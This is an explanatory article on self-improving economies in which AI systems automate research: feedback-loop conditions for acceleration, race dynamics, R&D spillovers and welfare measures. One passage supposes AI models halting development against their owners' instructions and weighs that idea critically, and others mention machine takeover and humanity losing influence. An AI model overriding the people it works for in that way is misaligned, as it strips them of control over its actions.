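# Keeping Self-Improving Economic Systems Aligned with Collective Welfare

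## Economies in which machines do the research

A self-improving economic system is a company, an industry or a whole economy whose output improves, or pays for, its means of innovation. Almost every technology works this way to some degree; better lathes, for example, cut the parts for better lathes. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to do research, including the research that produces better AI systems. Economists and AI developers now ask how fast a self-improving economic system could improve, whether it would serve people in general, and what could steer it if it did not.

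### How research pays for research

An ordinary innovating firm, such as a maker of industrial pumps, might spend $10 million in a year on engineers and test rigs. The engineers find a design that uses less electricity, customers pay more for it, and the new pump brings in $15 million of extra profit. The firm can then afford a larger research budget the next year, and the cycle repeats.

Two things limit growth in this loop. Engineers make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more engineering. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes this as the typical way growth slows. Also, the money from a better pump pays the engineers' salaries, but the pump does not make them any better at inventing pumps.

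The firm could also hand part of the work to AI systems, which simulate a thousand impeller shapes overnight, write the control software and sift the test data. This is automated innovation, meaning research and development (R&D) in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work that produces new ideas, products or methods. The firm's research capacity now depends on how much computing power it can rent as well as how many engineers it can hire, but the pump it develops still does not improve the AI.

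In a company that develops AI models, the product does research, so improving the product improves the researcher. A better model writes better training code and runs more experiments, which help to produce the next model. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, in which AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems, which contribute more in turn. But *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, although Claude already produced more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's codebase.

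Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish two loops. In the first, better algorithms make a model more capable, and the more capable model helps to find better algorithms. In the second, a more capable model earns more, and the earnings buy chips and data that make the next model more capable still. The pump maker has only a version of the second loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can start without an economy-wide boom, because the growing revenue of a single AI company is enough. For now, though, AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investors, so the loop depends more on what investors expect later models to earn than on what current models earn.

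Guesses about how much faster research would go differ enormously. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an imaginary laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 work on small gains within current methods and 200 look for new ones. The essay starts from a figure given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-led research makes a laboratory's use of computing power about 400 percent more efficient each year. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by ten, and plenty of good ideas were waiting for somebody with the time to try them, the yearly gain might also rise tenfold, to 4,000 percent.

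The essay considers this unlikely. If the human staff were already finding most of the worthwhile gains, the figure might double to 800 percent, or rise to 480. The 200 people looking for new methods would test their ideas far more quickly, but nobody knows how many good methods are left to find, or how many of them require collecting new data in the physical world. If computing power stayed scarce, people would also still have to argue over which experiments got it. The essay offers these numbers only as illustrations, but they show why we can infer little about the speed of progress from the fact that AI does the research.

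### Gains and losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. The pump maker's research has large external benefits. Rivals study the new pump and copy what they can, and customers may save more on electricity than the extra they paid for the machine. The firm collects none of these gains, so it has too little reason to do worthwhile research. In a survey of work on competition and innovation, the economist Gilbert cites studies in which the social return to R&D (the gain to society as a whole) exceeds the investor's private return. If this were the only externality, the case for speeding up research in general would be strong.

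A race, meaning competition that rewards finishing before rivals as well as doing the work well, can instead lead firms to spend more on speed than it is worth to society. Suppose a patent worth $100 million goes to whichever firm finishes a drug first. One firm will finish in ten months. A second could finish in nine by spending $30 million, so it enters, wins and clears $70 million. Patients get the drug one month sooner. If that month is worth $5 million to them, society has spent $30 million for a $5 million benefit. The second firm still profits because it takes the patent from the first without having to compensate it for the loss.

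Calling that race wasteful is a judgement about collective welfare, which means how well the lives of everyone affected go, under a stated rule for adding up or comparing gains and losses. The example used a crude rule that only added up dollars. Someone who counted each dollar of benefit to patients as heavily as seven dollars to shareholders would put the benefit at $35 million and approve of the race. The rule has to be stated because people who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts by using different rules.

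AI development has both positive and negative externalities, and on a larger scale. A model that helps discover a medicine benefits people who never pay its developer, while a developer that rushes to beat a rival may harm people who had no say in the decision. Economic theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Speed, aim and distribution

Arguments about automated research tend to conflate three questions: how fast innovation goes, what it is used for, and who gains or loses by it. Someone who calls for a slowdown may be objecting to weapons research, or to the loss of a particular kind of job. A society can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A country could double the pace of its medical research and spend the whole increase on treating baldness. It could also cure a serious disease but leave the cure too expensive for most patients.

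A market may misdirect research even when the most profitable problems are also the most valuable to society. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models how a market divides research effort among open problems in this case, and finds that it puts too many resources into the most valuable ones and tackles them too soon. This happens because a researcher who joins a crowded field lowers the chance of success for those already in it and has no reason to count that loss. A policy that changed only the total amount of research would not correct this crowding.

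Speed does affect distribution, however. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its pace. They mention that some economists argue this happened in the "China shock", when American workers lost manufacturing jobs to rapidly growing Chinese imports. They also expect that a rapid acceleration could turn a small technical lead into a large gap in power between companies or between states. Going slower would give workers and legislatures more time, but it would not determine who owns the models at the end, and power could still become concentrated gradually.

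### Aligning a model and aligning an economy

In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to a single model, which is aligned when it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. An economic system is aligned when its incentives lead to outcomes that people in general would endorse. Engineers can study a model's alignment by testing the model, but studying an economic system's alignment means asking what happens when every company, investor and government in it follows its incentives.

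One way an economy of obedient models can go wrong is through competition between the companies that use them. Two companies might each have a model that follows instructions perfectly. Both would prefer that they each take a year to test their next systems, but each fears losing the market if it waits alone, so each instructs its model to build a successor as quickly as possible. The models would do as they were told, and the companies would end up moving faster than either wanted.

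The owners' purposes may be bad as well. In the second of three futures that Anthropic sketches, AI systems do most of the work of AI development while people still set the directions and judge the results. Even with people in control, the company lists dangers that include authoritarian governments surveilling whole populations and influence operations that tailor manipulation to each individual. Cunningham and colleagues likewise list misaligned AI as only one of several effects of a rapid acceleration. The others include lagging institutions and imbalances of power, which would remain concerns even if every model followed its instructions.

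If models became capable and well-meaning enough, they might solve the coordination problem for us, and Anthropic allows that future systems could be wise enough to halt development themselves. But a model that stops work when its owner wants it to continue is disobeying its owner. This solution therefore depends on models that serve people in general, even against the instructions of a customer or a government. Few companies have an obvious commercial reason to build such a model, and many people would not want one to exist. Relying on one would also make aligning the economy depend on aligning the model, and somebody would still have to decide what "people in general" would endorse.

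Good incentives would not be enough without reliable models either, because a well-governed industry could still release a system its engineers had misunderstood. The two problems also interact, since competition affects how long a company spends checking a model before using it to build the next one.

### A short history of the idea

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, a task now called model alignment.

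Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed to educate a machine as intelligent as Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He foresaw unemployment and feared that rival machines would come into conflict. He thought there should eventually be only one machine, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge. His guess for the date was 1978.

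The best-known version of this argument is Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. He thought that the explosion would unquestionably occur, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, even with machines that can do all the research, if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

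Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, and it made the outcome depend on the machine's docility. Good later came to doubt that condition. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, reports that in a 1998 biographical note, Good, then eighty-two, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

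Economists had meanwhile modeled such rivalry without considering intelligent machines. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms compete for a known flow of rewards that goes only to the first to innovate. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated this model in *Market structure and innovation*. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in selling existing products reduces innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research increases it, possibly beyond the level that is best for society. They added that a market could end up with research that is too fast but takes too little technical risk. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* attributes part of the waste to the number of entrants, since an industry can do too much research even when each firm in it does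 too little.

These possibility results give conditions under which a race runs too fast, but they do not establish whether any actual industry meets those conditions. In the 2010s, the first formal models of AI races kept the prize for arriving first and added a choice about safety. In these models, a developer can gain speed by skimping on precautions, which exposes everyone to the resulting danger.

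By 2026 the competitors were describing the race themselves. Anthropic wrote that more time to deal with the technology would probably be a good thing, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. In July, 1,386 employees of companies that develop the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic and the employees have a stake in this account, and a company that blames its speed on its rivals is also excusing itself. But economists had derived the same pressure some forty-five years earlier, assuming only that whoever finishes first wins a prize.

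## How automated research speeds up later research

An AI company's lead is worth more if it helps the company pull further ahead, which would happen if each better model sped up the research behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out how strong this effect is. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which is growth in AI capabilities that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They use this concept instead of recursive self-improvement, which has no agreed definition.

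### The condition for acceleration

Automated research speeds up later research by improving algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models contribute more to developing the next algorithms.

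Rising difficulty works against this, as it does for the pump maker. In industries from farming to semiconductors, researchers have needed ever more effort to keep up the same rate of progress. AI progress will accelerate by itself only if each improvement brings in enough extra research effort to more than offset the added difficulty of the next. Cunningham and colleagues write this as a product:

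return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. If the return is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

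The condition comes from a standard economic model of innovation. In the model, a 1 percent rise in existing efficiency directly raises new improvements by p percent, and a 1 percent rise in research effort raises them by q percent. Because the loop also turns higher efficiency into more research effort, the total effect of a 1 percent rise in efficiency is p percent plus q times the percentage rise in effort. Progress accelerates if this total is more than 1 percent, because the improvements then grow faster than the stock they add to. Subtracting p from both sides of this inequality and dividing by 1 − p gives the condition that the product above must exceed 1, where q / (1 − p) is the return to research. If the product is below 1, progress slows down unless somebody adds more people or chips.

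### Testing the condition on recent figures

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and the chips for experiments. To convert efficiency into capability, they use 6.5, the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that a better algorithm raises capability as much as a proportional increase in computing power would. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index.

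Nobody has measured the remaining number, the elasticity of research effort to capability, so they solved for the value needed to meet the condition. That value is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

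The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude multiplied their output by four. That works out to an average gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by slightly less than 50 percent, but effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing.

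The average is probably below even 9 percent. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, who guessed how much they would have produced without any AI models. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, though it found the overall claim plausible. The respondents were also judging Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between two other models. A researcher who gets through four times as much work does not quadruple research effort, because the company still has the same chips for running experiments.

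An average over 16 points also doesn't show how the gain per point changed. Early models contributed almost nothing to research, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to. If the first eight points had raised output by 20 percent in total, the last eight would have to account for the rest of the fourfold increase, or about 15 percent per point, which is right at the threshold.

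The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency go as high as tenfold, and using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But if research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, as seems likely, the threshold would rise again. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would need figures only the companies have, such as how much they spend on running AI researchers.

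### What companies and outsiders have measured

Most direct evidence about automated research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

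Choosing what to work on has proved harder to automate than carrying out the work. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models to propose a next step. In 64 percent of cases, a separate Claude model that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the researcher's choice, up from 51 percent for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. Because the sample included only moments when the researcher chose badly, a score above 50 percent does not mean that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

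In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

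OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. However, the share measures the computing power OpenAI used rather than the results it got, and a share can grow 100-fold if it starts near zero.

Outside measurements have been less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive. METR also paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled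 off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human work held up much better. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that agents may do best on code that experts have not already improved, which is one reason for caution about the 52-fold speed-up.

### Bottlenecks

The economist Jones (2025) models AI's effect on a field of research as depending on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. In AI research, experiments may be one bottleneck. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its 2024 research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A model that designs ten times as many experiments is of little help to a company that lacks the computing power to run them. Better judgement about which experiments to run could make up for some of the shortage, but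 Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far research labour can replace computing power were inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data as another input that could hold progress back.

A fixed supply of chips could also limit the usefulness of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. If many discoveries help only at large scale, a company that stopped adding chips would soon have algorithms it could not benefit from. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies had good reason to look for methods that suit large scale because they kept adding chips. With a fixed supply, they would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and they might find them.

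Human work is a bottleneck as well. Anthropic expects that if Claude writes code faster than people can review it, review will limit the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this problem in its condition for acceleration. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the tasks and research requires every task in fixed proportion. However efficient the AI becomes, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people working alone, because people still have to do the last tenth. If AI instead learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

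Both capability and efficiency therefore have to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli estimates a return for each that must exceed 1. The return for capability is 3.45. This estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The return for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold, and the published rates of progress behind it differ more than tenfold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli stresses that the data are too weak to treat this percentage as a probability. The model also leaves out experiments, so a shortage of chips for running them could stop an acceleration even if both conditions were met.

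This is consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues compare their threshold with how much AI has helped researchers so far. Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress is heading as AI takes over more of the tasks, so a loop that is too weak in 2026 could still meet them later.

### Spurts that run out

Acceleration might also start and then stop. AI is likely to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, as when speeding up existing code, and less with designing new kinds of model. Suppose training spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will be rapid at first. But even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the process AI cannot improve. Some improvements are also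 limited in themselves. For example, code that runs a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double in speed.

A temporary spurt in self-improvement can have lasting effects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated a feedback loop that amplifies itself for a while and then weakens as ideas become harder to find. In the simulation, AI reached broad competence across a set of economically or scientifically relevant tasks after about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the loop for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The gain in capability outlasted the spurt because earlier advances remain even when new ideas become scarce. A new scientific approach could open up more ideas and start another spurt.

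### Paying for more chips

The calculations so far hold the supply of chips fixed, so they leave out the loop in which revenue pays for more chips and data. Training on more chips raises capability even if the algorithms stay the same, and using more chips to run experiments and AI researchers improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the loop through algorithms, so together they can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

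When several stocks grow at once, a single elasticity is not enough to determine whether growth accelerates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition using a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage rise in additions to one stock, such as chips, when another stock, such as algorithmic efficiency, rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the feedback loops together magnify an increase once it has spread through all the stocks.

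Suppose that a 1 percent rise in either algorithmic efficiency or the stock of chips increases additions to itself by 0.6 percent and additions to the other by 0.5 percent. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.6 is less than 1. But when both rise by 1 percent, additions to each rise by 1.1 percent. Growth accelerates because this combined effect, the dominant eigenvalue, is greater than 1.

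Davidson and colleagues extend this to the whole economy. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the work, they report that growth in their model becomes explosive once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research. Automating a task in computing hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

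No real economy can produce infinite output, and the 13 percent figure depends on an assumption that rules out bottlenecks. In the model, companies can always raise output by adding more AI to the tasks it can do, even if the tasks that need humans fall far behind. Davidson and colleagues believe that bottlenecks matter in reality and would gradually slow AI-driven growth unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold might not grow dramatically for many decades.

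Other economists put more weight on machines that produce goods than on machines that do research. In a review of the literature on growth under advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating R&D would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are the judgements of researchers at one organisation, and a loop that is more likely to sustain itself is not necessarily faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one through algorithms. They also cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the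 cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Fast AI research in a slow economy

AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little. The loop requires models that are good at improving algorithms, but they need not be good at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to favour work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Jobs in which it takes months to learn whether a decision was right would produce much less training data. Narrow progress could still spread to other work, for instance if it led to a model that learned new jobs from only a few examples.

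The evidence from ordinary firms fits this picture so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. These gains are far smaller than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. However, executives may not notice small gains, and a firm's accounts do not capture everything that AI does for people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran experiments asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn.

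If automated research mainly sped up progress in software and mathematics, the economic loop would weaken, because customers in other fields would have less reason to pay for each new model. Investors could continue funding development for a time if they expected broader abilities to follow.

### When improvements spread between companies

Companies also speed up one another's research by reading each other's papers, using the same software and hiring each other's staff. Burtsev studies how this affects the condition for acceleration, using a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, which is the average number of people each patient infects. For a single company, the number is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further improvements become harder. The boost counts only what survives testing and reaches the next model. When the number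 is above 1, each improvement leads to an even larger amount of further improvement, so the process amplifies itself.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research makes both the improvements and the added difficulty arrive sooner, but it does not change the reproduction number. A company can therefore advance very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or slowly with one above 1, and we cannot tell from a chart of rising benchmark scores which is the case.

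For a group of companies, the reproduction number is again the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix, which now records how much each company's improvements help itself and the others. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.8 when working alone. If an improvement at either one also gives the other a boost of 0.3, the number for the pair is 1.1, so the process is self-amplifying even though neither company could sustain it alone. Inspectors who examined each company separately and ignored its effect on the other would miss this.

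Burtsev compares an open industry, in which companies learn a lot from one another, with a closed one, in which they share little. The open industry puts in less research effort but takes 2.8 years to get from broad competence to a much higher level that Burtsev calls superintelligence, while the closed industry takes 6.1. As before, Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet measured how much one laboratory's discoveries speed up another's. Another drawback of secrecy in the simulation is that the trailing laboratories fall further behind. The leader in the closed industry starts at a reproduction number of 1 and the others start below it, and as the leader's gains accumulate, little of what it learns reaches them.

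## What it means for innovation to serve collective welfare

We can judge whether innovation serves collective welfare by asking how much value it creates, how people share that value, and whether they keep enough influence over the economy to change its course. Innovation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. AI research as a whole may go faster when discoveries spread between companies, but faster research is not a benefit in itself.

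*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Such an economy would create a lot of value and might even share it evenly. Conversely, voters with full control of their economy might ban a machine that makes cheaper shoes to protect a few hundred shoemakers, and everyone else would pay more for shoes.

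### Why companies do too little research, and sometimes too much

Companies have too little reason to do research when other people share the gains. Economists use the term "knowledge spillovers" for what other firms learn from that research. Spillovers can reach firms that have never competed with the innovator, as when a maker of ship propellers learns from a new pump.

Taking customers from rivals has the opposite effect. Suppose the new pump earns its maker $15 million, of which $10 million is profit that a rival used to make on an older pump. Leaving aside what customers gain, the research creates only $5 million of new profit, but the firm would spend up to $15 million on it. A patent race encourages too much research for the same reason.

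The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He estimated that innovators at first keep 7 percent of the gains as extra profit and that this profit shrinks by 20 percent a year, which would leave an innovator with about 2 cents of each dollar of benefit after five years.

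Such a low share is good news by the test of distribution, since almost all the gain goes to other people, but by the test of value it suggests that innovators have too little reason to innovate. It is also less good for investors. The value of "new economy" companies rose by close to $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if those companies could keep 90 percent of the gains from a tripling of productivity growth. If AI companies also keep only a small part of the value they create, they will have less revenue to spend on more chips than their investors expect.

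Nordhaus's figure does not separate knowledge spillovers from the effect of taking customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by using the fact that some firms share a technology without sharing customers. They measured how close two firms are in technology by the kinds of patents they hold, and how close they are in products by the industries they sell in. For each firm, they then added up the research of all the others, giving more weight to those with similar technology:

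knowledge available to firm i = sum over other firms j of (technological closeness of i and j × research stock of j)

Closeness is 1 if two firms' patents fall into the same classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no class in common. A similar sum, using closeness in products, measures how much research a firm's rivals do. The propeller maker's research would count only toward the pump maker's first sum, while a rival pump maker's research would count toward both.

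Bloom and colleagues concluded that the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis on 1,985 American firms with data up to 2015 and put the ratio at about four. An extra $100 of R&D brought society a return of about $58, compared with $14 for the firm that paid for it. Research by other firms with similar technology raised a firm's market value and productivity. Research by rivals lowered its market value but had no detectable effect on its productivity, as we would expect if rivals' research hurts a firm mainly by taking its customers.

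A boom in some technology could produce part of this pattern by leading every firm in the field to do more research and making each of them more valuable. Both studies therefore used changes in tax incentives, which affect research spending for reasons largely unrelated to such booms. In the later study, this correction cut the estimated effect of knowledge spillovers on market value by two-thirds but left the effect on productivity about the same. The productivity result is more reassuring because higher productivity is closer to a gain for society than a higher share price is.

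Lucking and colleagues also found that when rivals' research was 10 percent higher, a firm's own research spending was 5.4 percent higher relative to its sales. The firms may have been racing to keep up with one another, but they may also have been responding to the same opportunities.

The ratio of four is much less dramatic than Nordhaus's 2.2 percent because the two figures measure different things. Nordhaus estimated the innovators' share of all the gains from innovation, including customers' gains. Lucking and colleagues estimated the return to a little extra research, and they measured output by firms' sales, which leave out much of the benefit to customers.

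### Whether the estimates apply to automated research

All these figures come from research done by people, in industries where companies could often learn from each other without competing. The companies that develop the most capable AI models use similar methods and sell to the same customers. When one makes a discovery, the others may learn a great deal from it but also lose a great deal of business, and an average over thousands of ordinary firms does not show which effect is larger. But Bloom and colleagues found that small firms produce lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches. This suggests that AI research has large spillovers, since a general-purpose model is the opposite of a niche product.

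Automation could also change how long innovators stay ahead. If AI systems can study a competitor's product and reproduce it in weeks, profits will shrink by more than 20 percent a year, and companies will have less reason to pay for research. But a company that keeps its best model for its own use gives competitors little to copy, and could capture much more than 2 percent of the value it creates.

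Lucking and colleagues measured the return to slightly more research, but automation could multiply research many times. Returns would fall if good ideas became scarce. They would also be lower if progress were narrow in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, because better programming and mathematics help other people only to the extent that they lead to something those people can use.

Sales figures also leave out harm to people outside the market, and they cannot include the risk of a future catastrophe, which society has to weigh against growth. The high average return to R&D is therefore a good argument for research on batteries or vaccines but a weak one for speeding up AI research.

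### Adding up gains and losses

The estimates above treat a dollar as equally good whoever receives it. To take distribution into account, economists use a social welfare function, which is a formula that combines everyone's situation into a single number. A common one is

W = sum over all people of c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

where c is a person's income and η, the Greek letter eta, measures aversion to inequality. The formula would divide by zero if η were exactly 1, so in that case economists add up the logarithms of people's incomes instead.

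In this formula, an extra dollar for someone with income c adds c^(−η) to the total. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar for someone who earns $30,000 counts five times as much as a dollar for someone who earns $150,000. If η is 2, it counts 25 times as much.

Consider a town of 100 people in which ninety workers earn $50,000 each and ten owners earn $150,000 each, for a total of $6 million. Automated research doubles the town's output to $12 million, but competition from machines cuts the workers' incomes to $30,000 each. The owners receive the remaining $9.3 million, or $930,000 each.

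If η is 0, welfare has doubled. If η is 1, each worker's loss counts as ln(30,000/50,000), or about −0.51, and each owner's gain as ln(930,000/150,000), or about 1.82. The ninety losses add up to −46 and the ten gains to 18, so welfare has fallen. The fall is as large as if everyone's income in the town had dropped from $55,800 to $42,300. Welfare falls whenever η is above about 0.6, so even someone with a fairly mild aversion to inequality would call this change a loss.

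The owners gained $7.8 million and the workers lost $1.8 million. The owners could compensate the workers in full with less than a quarter of their gain, and everyone would be at least as well off as before. Whether the new technology reduces welfare therefore depends on taxes and ownership as well as the technology.

Research on happiness gives some guidance on the value of η. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Stevenson, discusses the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks. Surveys from many countries show that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10 percent raise brings a similar gain in well-being to a rich person and a poor one. If we simply add up people's well-being, we get the formula with η equal to 1.

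But people in these surveys rate their lives on a ten-point scale, and nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Surveys also cannot settle how much priority society should give to people who are badly off. Someone who thinks a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to a miserable person than to a happy one would choose a value above 1.

### What GDP leaves out

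Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces for final use in a year. GDP adds up dollars regardless of who receives them, so judging an economy by its GDP amounts to setting η at 0.

GDP also misses most of the value of anything free. If a free chatbot answers a question that someone would have paid a lawyer $200 to answer, GDP falls by $200 until the lawyer finds other work, even though the person who asked is better off. The value GDP misses may be large for AI, judging by experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on what chatbots are worth to their users.

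GDP also leaves out losses that nobody compensates. If a data centre keeps its neighbours awake, GDP includes the computing services and subtracts nothing for the lost sleep. If the neighbours then buy thicker windows, GDP goes up again. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in the Industrial Revolution. Britain's output per head grew for decades, but Stevenson reports that life expectancy in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s, with coal smoke and poor sanitation among the main causes.

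Even a perfect measure of income would leave out other parts of a good life. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu treats income, happiness, and meaning and purpose as related but distinct. People in poor countries are more likely than those in rich ones to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning, although Stevenson notes that the difference disappears once researchers account for religion. In Japanese government data, people's sense of purpose was only weakly related to income and much more strongly related to volunteering and community life.

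If AI took over people's work, higher incomes might not make up for the loss of purpose. How much purpose they would lose is less clear, because many jobs provide little. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt more meaning and purpose after they retired.

### Wages and jobs during a transition

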